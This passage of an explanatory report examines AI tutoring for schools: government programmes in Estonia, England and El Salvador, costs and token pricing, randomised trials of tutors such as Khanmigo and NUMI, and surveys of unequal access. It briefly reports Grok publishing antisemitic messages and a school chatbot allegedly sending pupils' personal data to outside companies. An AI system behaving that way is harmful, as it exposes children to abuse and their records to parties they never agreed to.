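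Pupils got the app later than planned. *Estonia* (2025), from the European Union's education information network Eurydice, gave 1 September 2025 as the start date for 20,000 pupils. But Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until parliament changed the law that December, and pupils gained access in late January 2026. Teachers had had premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts since August 2025. By March, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and in May the education minister put the figure at about half of the 20,000, according to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026).

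The pilot budget is €200 per eligible pupil, about eight times what CSU pays per person for ChatGPT Edu, before converting euros to dollars. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the Estonian budget also covers the teachers' programme and a research study, and the app is specially built. A government may spend this much to introduce AI tutoring carefully, and tokens are probably a small part of the cost.

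The Estonian state pays half the programme's cost only as long as companies pay the other half. Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn, said it would contribute €3,700, which with the state's matching money would cover about 37 pupils at the pilot's average cost. In the 2026/27 school year the programme is expanding to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach pupils up to about 16. Basic-school pupils can't use the app yet because the programme is training their teachers first, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. The programme's director, Ivo Visak, acknowledges in the article that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale. For now they do so without the programme's data terms or its app, which asks pupils questions before giving answers.

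England is paying companies to develop AI tutoring tools. Few tutoring tools on the market provide full tutoring, according to the contract award. Early in 2026 the government invited companies to build AI tutors with teachers, and Government Technology's *Edtech companies invited to develop AI tutoring tools* reported that each successful bidder would get £300,000. Eight won, including Google, Pearson and Eedi, and share £2.88 million equally, according to Schools Week, an education newspaper. That is £360,000 each, which equals £300,000 plus 20 per cent value added tax. Schools are due to get the tools by the end of 2027.

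Google has since left the list without explaining why, and the other seven companies remain on it. The government told Schools Week that it would not offer one supplier better terms than the others and that it moves to the next suitable supplier when it can't agree terms.

In its first announcement, the UK government said the tools could help up to 450,000 pupils a year on free school meals in Years 9 to 11, roughly ages 13 to 16. A later UK government page gives the same figure for Years 9 and 10 alone. The £2.88 million comes to £6.40 for each of the 450,000 pupils, but it pays only for development. According to Find Tender's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), the official procurement record, the company that makes a prototype keeps the intellectual property in it. Unless the government negotiates a price in advance, suppliers can set their own when schools buy the tools.

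El Salvador's programme is the largest of the four and the least documented. In December 2025 the government and xAI announced that they would bring Grok, xAI's chatbot, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. Estonia's pilot, which spent its first five months on teachers and the law, has one-fiftieth as many pupils. Five months before the agreement, Grok had published antisemitic messages on the social network X, so the safeguards for children matter at least as much as the price. Only figures on pupils' use could show whether the programme has met its target.

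### When a supplier fails

Los Angeles is the best-known example of a school system that lost its supplier. In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District launched a chatbot called Ed, which a start-up called AllHere had built under a contract worth up to $6 million. About three months later AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off. AllHere then went bankrupt. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, alleging that she had greatly exaggerated the company's revenue and number of customers.

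A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot had unnecessarily sent pupils' personal details to outside companies. A district that contracts with a start-up may therefore lose both the product and control over records the product has already shared.

Cheaper tokens would not have saved AllHere, and they might make such failures more common, because they let a small company offer a tutor with little money of its own. A school can limit the damage by paying as the supplier delivers and by requiring it to return or delete pupils' data if the company closes. Large suppliers carry a different risk, as England found, because Google can withdraw from a school programme without endangering its business.

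### Whether today's prices will last

Nils Lehr objects to Roodman and Bye that investors are covering AI companies' losses. The objection matters more to schools than to most buyers. A programmer can change models in an afternoon, but a district that changes AI tutors has to retrain teachers and check the new product's privacy terms. If companies are selling below cost to win customers, schools that commit now may face higher prices later.

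Company accounts give the objection some support. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and a $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit in the second, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its sales don't grow as planned, it will have a strong reason to charge more.

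Revenue 3.3 per cent higher at the same cost would have covered the operating loss, so that loss would not by itself force a large price rise. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge, unrelated to the cost of running models, on notes that investors can convert into shares.

Neither figure shows whether Anthropic sells a token for less than it costs to generate. Suppose a company earns $10 million from tokens that cost $4 million to generate and spends $8 million on research. It loses $2 million, even though its tokens sold for more than they cost to generate. A company can also make a profit overall while losing money on a free app or on the heaviest users of a flat subscription. To settle the question for a particular model, an outsider would need to know what that model's tokens cost to generate, which company-wide accounts don't list separately.

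The objection still applies in the long run. If token prices cover only the cost of running today's models, investors are paying to develop the next ones and may want that money back.

The main reply is that competition can limit any price increase. Gundlach and colleagues argue that hosts of open-weight models can charge little more than the running cost, so tutoring companies could switch to them if OpenAI or Anthropic raised prices sharply. The mathematics assistant that one university ran on its own computers shows that costs can be low without investor subsidies, though the university's internal charge may leave out some overheads. Developers also can't withdraw an open-weight model once they have published it, so a company can keep running a good one even if its developer stops releasing new versions.

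This protects buyers only where an open-weight model is good enough. In the truss tests by Apostolakis and colleagues, open-weight models gave in to mistaken students far more often than proprietary ones. A tutoring company that switched to save money might have to accept more of these errors or spend more on checking. Hosts of open-weight models may also be losing investors' money, which would make their prices a less reliable guide to cost.

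Competition between hosts also gives little help to a school that has bought a complete product, because the school can't replace the model inside it. The seller can raise the price or tighten the limits while tokens get cheaper, as Google did with Education Plus. Google also gives schools what it calls promotional access to some new AI features before it enforces limits. It scheduled limits on AI-made presentations in Google Slides to begin on 1 September 2026. A teacher who had planned a term's lessons around unlimited use would have faced the cap at the start of the school year, even if the licence price hadn't changed.

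## Randomised trials: whether pupils use AI tutors and learn from them

A school can buy an AI tutor for as little as $10 per pupil per year, but it only helps if pupils use it and learn from it. Researchers have tested this with randomised trials in Turkey, Nigeria, Ghana, Britain and the United States. Pupils with an AI tutor usually did at least as well as those without one. The gains ranged from about 0.06 standard deviations for a school year with Khanmigo to more than 0.3 for programmes that added sessions. Usage records from American schools show that many pupils barely use the tutor, even when the school sets aside time for it.

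### Chatbots that give away the answer

In a well-known trial in Turkish high schools, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned mathematics pupils to practise with no AI, with an open chat window to GPT-4, or with a guarded GPT-4 tutor that offered guidance. Both AI groups did better in practice than the no-AI group, especially the group with the guarded tutor. In a later exam without AI, the open-chat group scored lower than the no-AI group, while the guarded-tutor group scored about the same as the no-AI group. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that pupils may have lost interest in the guarded tutor once they realised it would not give them answers, but they say the true reason is unclear.

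An unrestricted chatbot can sometimes help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without an ordinary AI chatbot. Students with AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among those who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison may partly reflect differences between the students.

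Having teachers design the tools may also help. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their classes. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, and the tools raised scores on supervised, in-person exams.

Cheaper and better models don't remove the danger that Bastani and colleagues found. Stronger models could make an unrestricted chatbot more harmful to pupils who want to copy, because its answers would nearly always be right.

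### Programmes that adults organised

The largest gains come from programmes in which adults arranged the sessions or checked the tutoring. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a six-week after-school English programme for first-year senior secondary pupils in Nigeria. Pupils used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, with teachers present. They gained 0.31 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the control group to about its 62nd percentile. The World Bank, which published the study, presents it as a test of whether AI can serve as an after-school tutor, but the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the extra hours of English and the teacher's attention.

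In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use over WhatsApp. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that, across eleven schools, pupils who had two Rori sessions a week at school improved by about 0.36 SD more than pupils who did not. The sessions were added to ordinary teaching, so some of this gain may come from the extra time.

Two other trials kept a human tutor in the conversation. In one, Wang and colleagues tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors as they work with American school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the benefit was largest for pupils of the least experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

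*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on the British trial of Google's LearnLM, in which 165 pupils in five secondary schools practised mathematics on the Eedi platform. The researchers assigned each pupil to either pre-written hints or a live chat. For each chat session, they randomly chose whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them for an expert to approve. Pupils did at least as well with LearnLM's drafts as with a human alone. The chat opened by itself when an answer revealed a misconception, and pupils believed they were talking to a person, so they never had to decide to ask a machine for help. Getting pupils to do that turned out to be the main difficulty with Khanmigo.

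### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in state schools. It took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from autumn 2024 to spring 2026. The schools already ran daily remedial mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for groups of about four to eight pupils who were below grade level. In each school the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, available. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which mixed teaching by an adult, worksheets and other practice software. Only four schools used no software in these usual sessions.

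The outcome was a national mathematics test that the district already gave every pupil three times a year. Grades with Khanmigo gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than the others, or about 0.06 SD over a school year, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 53rd. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD for the second. These estimates include pupils who improved enough to leave the sessions. The implied second-year gain for pupils who stayed all year was 0.14 SD.

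The gain probably came from the exercises. An hour of practice in the trial raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study by Eames and colleagues estimated returns from Khan Academy without an AI tutor at 0.005 SD per hour on average and nearly 0.009 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Among the pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week improved more, but those who chatted more with the tutor did not, after allowing for skills mastered. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* similarly says that the foundation of learning through practice matters more than any single feature, including AI.

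Oreopoulos and Low also had records of what second-year pupils sent to Khanmigo. Of 563 pupils, 96 per cent messaged it at least once, but the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days. Even on exercises where they had made a mistake, pupils typically asked for help only 17 per cent of the time. Most messages were short.

| What the pupil sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
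| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A question about the mathematics, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Pupils' short answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo asks questions, and a number is often the right reply. One pupil demanded the answer, saying there was no point in trying again because the exercise was already marked wrong.

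These records also help to explain how Khan Academy can afford to sell Khanmigo so cheaply. Pupils averaged 1.7 chats a week with about four messages in each, or around 245 messages over 36 weeks, compared with 2,160 for the hypothetical pupil whose tutoring cost $18 a year in tokens. Oreopoulos and Low do not report token counts, but with the message lengths and instructions from that example, this usage would cost $1.27 a year on GPT-6.2 Sol and 6 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5, without caching. The district paid about $15 per pupil.

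### The same software with and without AI

The Khanmigo trial compared two whole programmes, so it cannot isolate the effect of the AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues isolated that effect in the same district in March 2026 with NUMI, a mathematics practice platform they built for the purpose. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils used it for one class period. All of them got videos, exercises, feedback and worked solutions, and a randomly chosen half also got an AI tutor beside each exercise. The researchers separately randomised which pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a rule known as mastery learning.

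Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about one question fewer on the first exercise. They were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake, and this benefit was larger under the mastery rule. On a short test without AI a week later, among pupils under the mastery rule, those who had had the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first topic they had practised. This difference is roughly as large as the gain from practising the topic at all, but it is only marginally significant, and the test had just one question for each type of exercise.

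The mastery rule makes copying less useful, because a pupil who lets the AI solve one question must still get the next three right. With the rule alone, pupils completed more questions and were 29 percentage points more likely to get three right in a row, but their test scores a week later were not clearly better. If the AI result holds up, it would suggest that help after a mistake matters more than the amount of practice, though a single class period is too short to settle that.

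In a trial in Taiwan, Chung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave nearly 800 high-school pupils the same AI tutor for a five-month after-school Python programming course. Half got a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem according to how the pupil was doing, and this group did better on the final exam. Chung put the difference at six to nine months of schooling but told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was not perfect. Pupils in this group practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others, which the researchers think explains their better results.

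### Pupils who never log in

The NUMI pupils had to use the software for one lesson. Schools find it much harder to get pupils to use a tutor over a school year. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reading platform in two American districts, where more than 80 per cent of the pupils were from disadvantaged families. One trial had 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5 at after-school programmes, and the other had 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3 during the school day. Schools were supposed to give every pupil at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks.

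The researchers randomly assigned pupils to use the platform alone or in a group of two to five with a human helper. In one district the helpers were after-school staff, and in the other they were middle-school pupils who did well in English. Helpers spent ten minutes checking in with pupils, then encouraged them and fixed technical problems while they used the platform for 15 minutes. Sessions closed with a short reflection. Helpers did not teach reading. Pupils working alone were meant to read on the platform for the full half hour.

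Of the pupils working alone, 39 per cent in the first district and 47 per cent in the second never opened the platform. The paper's summary gives averages of 2 to 5 minutes a week for those who did, but its tables show that these averages include the pupils who never logged in. Without them, the averages were about 4 minutes a week in the first district and 10 in the second. The company that makes the platform recommends at least 30. Most of the shortfall came from missed weeks, since pupils used the platform in only four or five weeks on average, and in those weeks they spent 13 minutes on it in the first district and 26 in the second.

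| Setting | Time set aside per week | Average use per pupil per week |
|---|---|---|
| Reading platform after school, alone | At least 60 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Reading platform after school, with a helper | At least 60 minutes, half of it on the platform | 3.2 minutes |
| Reading platform in school, alone | At least 60 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Reading platform in school, with a helper | At least 60 minutes, half of it on the platform | 9.7 minutes |
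| Khan Academy exercises in Tennessee | 125 to 200 minutes | 30 minutes |

Helpers raised the number of stories pupils read by 71 per cent in the first district and 80 per cent in the second. Over the whole study, they added about 22 minutes of time on the platform in the first district and about 98 minutes in the second. They did not detectably change the share of pupils who ever logged in. Robinson and colleagues found no improvement in reading. The estimated effects were slightly negative in both districts, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

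The effect of having a helper also varied between sites. At one after-school site, a helper raised use from about one minute a week to nearly seven, while at another, pupils with a helper used the platform slightly less than those without. No after-school site had more than 28 pupils in either group, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

Both groups had the platform, so these trials cannot show whether it teaches reading. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that low use does not necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because the pupils never came close to using it enough to test it.

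The Tennessee pupils used their software far more, probably because a teacher ran a daily session devoted mainly to the exercises. Even so, they practised for at most a quarter of the scheduled time, and lost some of the rest to assemblies, absences and testing. Pupils practise even less where use is voluntary. Oreopoulos and Low cite an estimate that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year.

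### Cheap and expensive models

If schools buy tutoring to raise test scores, the most useful price comparison would randomly assign learners to cheap and expensive models. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did this with adults, using new questions modelled on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The study recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, through the careers company Handshake, whose AI division funded the work, and offered each $50 per session. Participants took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with different questions.

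People with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, and people with a human tutor by 7.0. The AI tutors' effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores on the first test. An hour with an AI tutor cost on average from $0.067 for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, to $21.24 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Despite the more than 300-fold difference in price, Northcutt and colleagues detected no difference in learning between the 12 AI tutors they compared across both halves of the test.

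The tutors may still have differed in quality. Each taught only about 160 sessions, so a comparison between any two has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points, more than half the effect of tutoring. The result rules out a very large advantage for expensive models, but not a moderate one.

The researchers also describe Gemma as equivalent to expert human tutors at 1/918 of the cost per point gained. Their equivalence test allowed a difference of up to 4.1 points, 58 per cent of the gain from human tutoring. They ran the test separately for 12 tutors without correcting for the number of tests, and six passed. The figure of 918 assumes that human tutors cost $75 an hour, a rate from a tutoring company's price list. At the British rate of about $48 an hour for online tutors, it would be around 580. These objections hardly change the conclusion about cost, because the gap is so wide, but they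 weaken the claim that the teaching was equally good.

At these prices, the hypothetical pupil's 54 hours of tutoring a year would cost $3.60 with Gemma and $1,147 with GPT-5.5 Pro. These costs cover a lesson plan and practice problems as well as the conversation, which is one reason Gemma costs more than the basic figure of 91 cents for a cheap model. The figures can change with token prices, which Google had halved for Gemini 3.6 Flash, another model in the trial, by September 2026, though the new rates are a promotion that runs to the end of the year.

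An expensive model may have a disadvantage, because slow replies seem to put learners off. GPT-5.5 Pro took 31 seconds to answer, and GPT-5.4 mini took 1.9. On the mathematics half of the test, learners with faster tutors sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice questions right, and those who got more right improved more. The researchers found no such pattern in the verbal half. The pattern in mathematics might also have other causes, since they did not randomly vary reply speed.

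These findings also suggest that benchmark tests of teaching are limited predictors of learning. Expert tutors clearly preferred some models' lesson plans and practice problems to others', and Anthropic's models did well. But models that ranked low on teaching skill produced learning gains close to those of human tutors. Learners disputed about 11 per cent of GPT-5.4 mini's answers to mathematics practice questions, the highest rate of any model, but there was no detectable loss of learning over one hour.

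The participants were paid adults, and the study excluded sessions in which people sent the AI fewer than three messages or made fewer than five attempts at practice problems. Including these sessions changed the comparison with human tutors very little, because there were only 184. In a school, half the class may take part this little.

### Which pupils gain most

The trials offer little direct evidence on whether pupils who are behind gain more from AI tutoring than other pupils. Oreopoulos and Low studied only pupils below grade level, about two-thirds of whom qualified for free or reduced-price meals. Among these pupils, they found no clear difference in benefit by background, grade or earlier score, but their estimates were so imprecise that they could have missed all but large differences.

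So far, differences in how much pupils use the tutors have contributed more to inequality than differences in how much they benefit. Among pupils working alone on the reading platform, those who logged in tended to have higher reading scores beforehand and were less likely to receive special education. Robinson and colleagues point out that struggling pupils, who had the most to gain from the practice, were the least likely to do it. Teachers may have deliberately excused some of them, although the plan was for everyone to take part. Eames and colleagues found that weaker pupils gained less from each hour of Khan Academy practice, so equal time on the software might not close the gap.

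In the Taiwanese course, pupils new to Python gained more from the adapted sequence of problems than those who had programmed before, and pupils from less prestigious schools also seemed to benefit more. All the pupils had volunteered for the course, and many had highly educated parents. The Hechinger Report notes that the approach might work less well with unmotivated pupils who are behind at school.

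Pupils of weaker tutors benefited more in the Tutor CoPilot trial, which matters because schools often struggle to find experienced tutors. If the result holds elsewhere, giving inexperienced tutors AI help could reduce the difference between good and poor tutors. This could narrow the gap between pupils in a different way from giving them a chatbot.

### What a gain costs

Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Khanmigo programme cost about $15 extra per pupil per year, because the district already had staff running the sessions. For a gain of 0.06 standard deviations (SD), that is about $2.50 per 0.01 SD. They estimate that intensive human tutoring produces a yearly gain of 0.2 to 0.4 SD and costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000 for 0.3 SD, human tutoring would cost $100 per 0.01 SD, about 40 times as much.

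This comparison suits a district that already runs remedial sessions. A district without them would also have to pay for the staff. A 25-minute session every school day takes up 75 hours a year. At $47.64 an hour for staff and six pupils to a group, that costs about $595 per pupil. Adding the licence gives $610, or roughly $102 per hundredth of an SD if the gain is still 0.06, almost the same as human tutoring. The true figure is probably lower, because the control grades also had sessions with an adult, and the trial did not measure what those sessions taught. Even so, the low cost of the Khanmigo programme depends on staff whose time is already paid for.

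Cheaper tokens would hardly change these figures. If pupils used Khanmigo only as much as they did in Tennessee, free tokens would save Khan Academy perhaps a dollar per pupil on a middle-priced model. Even if it passed on the full saving, each hundredth of a standard deviation would cost only about 20 cents less.

Cost per unit of learning can also mislead when the total gain is small. A district that wants pupils to catch up by 0.3 SD in a year cannot reach that goal by buying each pupil five Khanmigo licences. Of the options here, only human tutoring has a long record of producing larger gains. The SCALE Initiative estimates that intensive tutoring adds between three and more than 15 months of learning.

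### How far the results apply

Most of these trials were short. The Nigerian programme lasted six weeks, NUMI one class period and the GRE sessions one hour. Northcutt and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether the learning lasted. Even in Tennessee, the first-year effect was too small for the researchers to tell whether it lasted through the summer.

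The models are also out of date. Bastani's and De Simone's teams used GPT-4, so their tutors may have made mistakes that a current one would not. But a better model does not make a pupil more willing to type a question. The main difficulty in the Tennessee trial, which ran until spring 2026, was that pupils didn't ask questions.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) addresses the problem that products change faster than researchers can test them. It describes rapid trials, led by school staff, of Medly, an AI tutor that gives feedback on written answers for GCSE science exams, which English pupils take at 16. The researchers compare Medly with pupils' ordinary revision and ask whether disadvantaged pupils benefit as much as others. Short trials can keep up with new versions of a product, but they are less able to detect whether gains fade or pupils slowly lose interest.

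Tests that resemble the practice material can exaggerate learning. The Tennessee schools used the same national test to choose each pupil's Khan Academy exercises and to measure the result, so some of the gain may come from practising the kind of question on that test. Oreopoulos and Low also plan to report results from Tennessee's own state test, which is not linked to the exercises. In Bastani's trial, high scores during practice poorly predicted what pupils could do alone.

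The comparison groups differ too much to rank the programmes by their results.

| Trial | Compared with | Result | What else differed besides the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English, six weeks | Pupils outside the programme | +0.31 SD | After-school time and teachers |
| Ghana, mathematics | Pupils without Rori | +0.36 SD | Two extra sessions a week |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo, two years | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 SD per school year | The exercises and how pupils moved through them |
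| Tennessee, NUMI, one lesson | The same software without AI | About +3 points on one topic, under the mastery rule | Nothing |
| GRE tutoring, one hour | Unrelated videos | +6.2 points | An hour of GRE practice |

The gains are smallest in trials with the strictest comparisons. Pupils who get an AI tutor instead of nothing also get extra teaching time, which may explain much of the larger gains. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group practising GRE questions alone, so they can't tell how much the conversation with the tutor added.

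### Human support or better software

Several researchers conclude from this evidence that human support matters more than the model. The SCALE Initiative recommends using AI to help tutors, not replace them. Its executive director for tutoring research, Susanna Loeb, told LA School Report that no solid research shows AI tutoring works at scale in the United States, and that the biggest finding is how few pupils use it. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may be the key factor.

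Some evidence supports this view. Helpers raised use of the reading platform even though they left pupils with half as much time on it. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) reports three earlier non-randomised studies of American middle school pupils who worked with both a human tutor and software. According to Robinson and colleagues, this kind of research finds that human support generally increases use and the number of tasks completed. The British and Nigerian programmes, which involved adults throughout, also produced good results.

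But an adult in the room does not guarantee that pupils learn from the AI. The Tennessee sessions had a teacher or specialist for every few pupils, and most pupils still ignored Khanmigo after a mistake. The helpers in the reading trials got pupils to read more stories but did not improve their scores. These results suggest that adults can get pupils to do exercises when the session consists of exercises, but that getting them to have a useful conversation with a machine is harder. No trial described here has randomly varied both human support and the quality of the model, so we don't yet know which matters more.

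Developers reply that they can redesign the tutor so that pupils don't have to ask for help. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed and says his remarks concerned the first version, launched three years earlier. He told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee results highlighted "how much motivation matters". In 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it activates during practice without the pupil asking. The Tennessee trial ended before its pupils received this redesign.

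In an earlier, smaller change in January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default shortly after the page loads. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. This was a weak test of the developers' argument because pupils must still choose to type. NUMI and Eedi went further. NUMI's mastery rule gave pupils a reason to understand the help, and Eedi's chat began when a pupil revealed a misconception. The evidence is stronger for designs like these than for chatbots that wait for a question, but researchers have not tested these designs over a full school year.

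Cheaper tokens make such designs affordable, even for a company that had to ration its tutor's replies in 2023. The 563 pupils with detailed records each made a mistake in about 100 exercise sessions over the year and contacted Khanmigo in only 17 of them. If Khanmigo had started a six-message conversation in all 100, the tokens would have cost about $3.36 per pupil on GPT-6.2 Sol and 17 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5, using the same assumptions as before. At GPT-4's launch prices, the cost would have been about $42, nearly three times the price of the licence.

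Low AI prices can also make help from human tutors more affordable. Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University, a pioneer of earlier tutoring software, is using new AI models to alert remote human tutors when a pupil is losing focus, so that they can step in. He told The Hechinger Report that his team is "having more success" with this approach. If one tutor can watch many pupils and help only those who have stopped working, a school might get much of the benefit of human attention for a fraction of the usual cost.

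## School and household surveys: unequal access within countries

Trials show what happens in schools where pupils are given an AI tutor. To learn who has one elsewhere, researchers survey principals, teachers, parents and teenagers. The answers depend on what the surveys ask about, because a school may have a contract for an AI tutor but no teacher trained to use it, and a pupil may use a chatbot every evening whatever the school provides. School purchases, teacher training, family subscriptions and pupil use therefore need to be considered separately.

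### What American schools provide

*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on American schools. Its survey of principals ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Of the 73,239 principals invited, 1,254 (1.7 per cent) replied. Campos and Singleton matched each reply to data on the school's pupils and neighbourhood, and weighted the replies so that the sample resembled American schools as a whole.

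They combined seven answers into an index of how far a school has built AI into its work.

| Component | How a school scores |
|---|---|
| Written AI policy | 0 for none, 1 for a policy, 2 if it covers at least three of five listed topics |
| Pupils' use | 1 if the school encourages it with clear rules |
| Teachers' use | Share of four dates, from June 2022 to June 2025, by which teachers were using AI |
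| Principal's own use | Share of four office tasks for which the principal uses AI |
| Future plans | 1 if the principal expects extensive or routine use within three years |
| AI tutoring | 1 if the school has a licence or contract |
| Teacher training | 0 for none, 1 for any by June 2025, 2 for training that passes a further test |

The paper states that further test differently in two places. In one, the principal must have found the training effective, and in the other, at least a quarter of the staff must have had two hours of it.

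The components use different scales, so Campos and Singleton first converted each into a standard score:

z = (school's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

They averaged the seven standard scores and rescaled the result to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored lower on the index, whether the researchers measured disadvantage by eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches, test scores or neighbourhood income. A school one standard deviation (SD) more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower. On the lunch measure, one SD is about 27 percentage points in the share of pupils who qualify. A difference of that size would move a school from the middle of the index to about the 46th percentile, and poverty by itself accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between schools. The estimated gap is 0.36 SD even between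 a school where no pupils qualify and one where all do.

Private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 SD lower than traditional public schools, a larger gap than the one linked to poverty. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, scored 0.24 to 0.33 SD lower. Money alone doesn't explain these gaps. Campos and Singleton suggest that independent schools may lack the support of a district, or may want less AI in the classroom.

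The index is also an imperfect measure of what pupils get. A school's score rises if its principal uses a chatbot to prepare meetings and has high expectations of AI, even if no pupil benefits. The strongest predictor of a high score was the principal's belief that AI had improved learning, which was associated with a score 0.5 SD higher. But principals supplied both this belief and the answers that make up the index, so part of this association may arise because optimistic principals answer both sets of questions more positively.

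Only 24 per cent of principals reported a licence or contract for an AI tutoring platform, the most direct measure of access to a tutor. This figure understates pupils' access, since a school may use Google's free Gemini app without counting it as a tutoring platform. About 90 per cent of principals named ChatGPT as an AI tool their teachers used and around half named Gemini, while specialist education products were in single figures.

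### Why poorer schools lag

Principals reported higher scores if their school had a budget for AI, had a teacher who championed it, or had spent federal pandemic-relief money on it. Thirteen per cent of schools had spent relief money this way. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools* gives the share as a third, but it seems to have included principals who weren't sure.

None of these factors explains the gap between richer and poorer schools. A factor can raise scores everywhere without changing the gap if poor schools have about as much of it as rich ones. Teacher champions, for example, would narrow the gap only if poor schools started with fewer of them.

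District size helped to explain the disadvantage gap, which shrank from about 0.11 to 0.07 SD, or by 36 per cent, when Campos and Singleton controlled for size. Also controlling for spending per pupil made little difference. A large district can write one policy, negotiate one contract and train teachers from many schools together, while a small one has to find staff time for each of these jobs. The estimate is rough because the link between district size and the index was imprecise.

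Large districts can also be slow to adopt AI tools. In Gonzalez's essay *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?* (2026), an English teacher near Chicago writes that the size of the city's public school system makes it particularly hard for its schools to get AI tools. At her own school, which receives federal Title I money because it serves many low-income pupils, a recent staff survey found little or no daily use of AI. Her district now has an AI committee with a seven-step plan, which starts with setting up a representative committee and assessing needs. This is one teacher's account and can't overturn a national average, but it shows why a contract may take a long time to reach a classroom even when the software is cheap.

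To test whether the principals who replied to their survey were unusual, Campos and Singleton randomly offered some principals $5, $10 or $20 for taking part. The offers raised the response rate from 1.3 per cent to between 1.8 and 1.9 per cent. The gaps did not change as these more reluctant principals joined, which suggests that the first to reply were not unusual. However, the offers brought in only a few more principals in every thousand. The result is therefore weak evidence about the 98 per cent who did not reply even when offered money, many of whom may have no interest in AI.

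### Teacher training and school rules

Differences by poverty are much larger for teacher training than for the Chicago index. RAND, an American research organisation, has repeatedly surveyed districts, principals and teachers since 2023.

| RAND survey | Low-poverty | High-poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Principals reporting guidance on AI, 2023–24 | 25% | 13% |
| Districts that had trained teachers on AI, autumn 2024 | 67% | 39% |

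The first row compares the schools with the least and the most poverty. In the same survey, RAND found that teachers and principals in poorer schools were less likely to use AI. The second row comes from a separate survey of districts. The share of all districts that trained teachers rose from 23 to 48 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. RAND then used districts' plans to project how many would have done so by autumn 2025. It expected nearly all low-poverty districts to have provided training by then, as Langreo reported, and a gap to remain.

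Training may catch up later in poor districts, as it often does with new technology, but until then pupils in richer districts have teachers with a year or two more practice. These surveys also don't measure what the training covered, so a district counts as having trained its teachers whether it gave them an hour's talk about cheating or a term of practice with an AI tutor.

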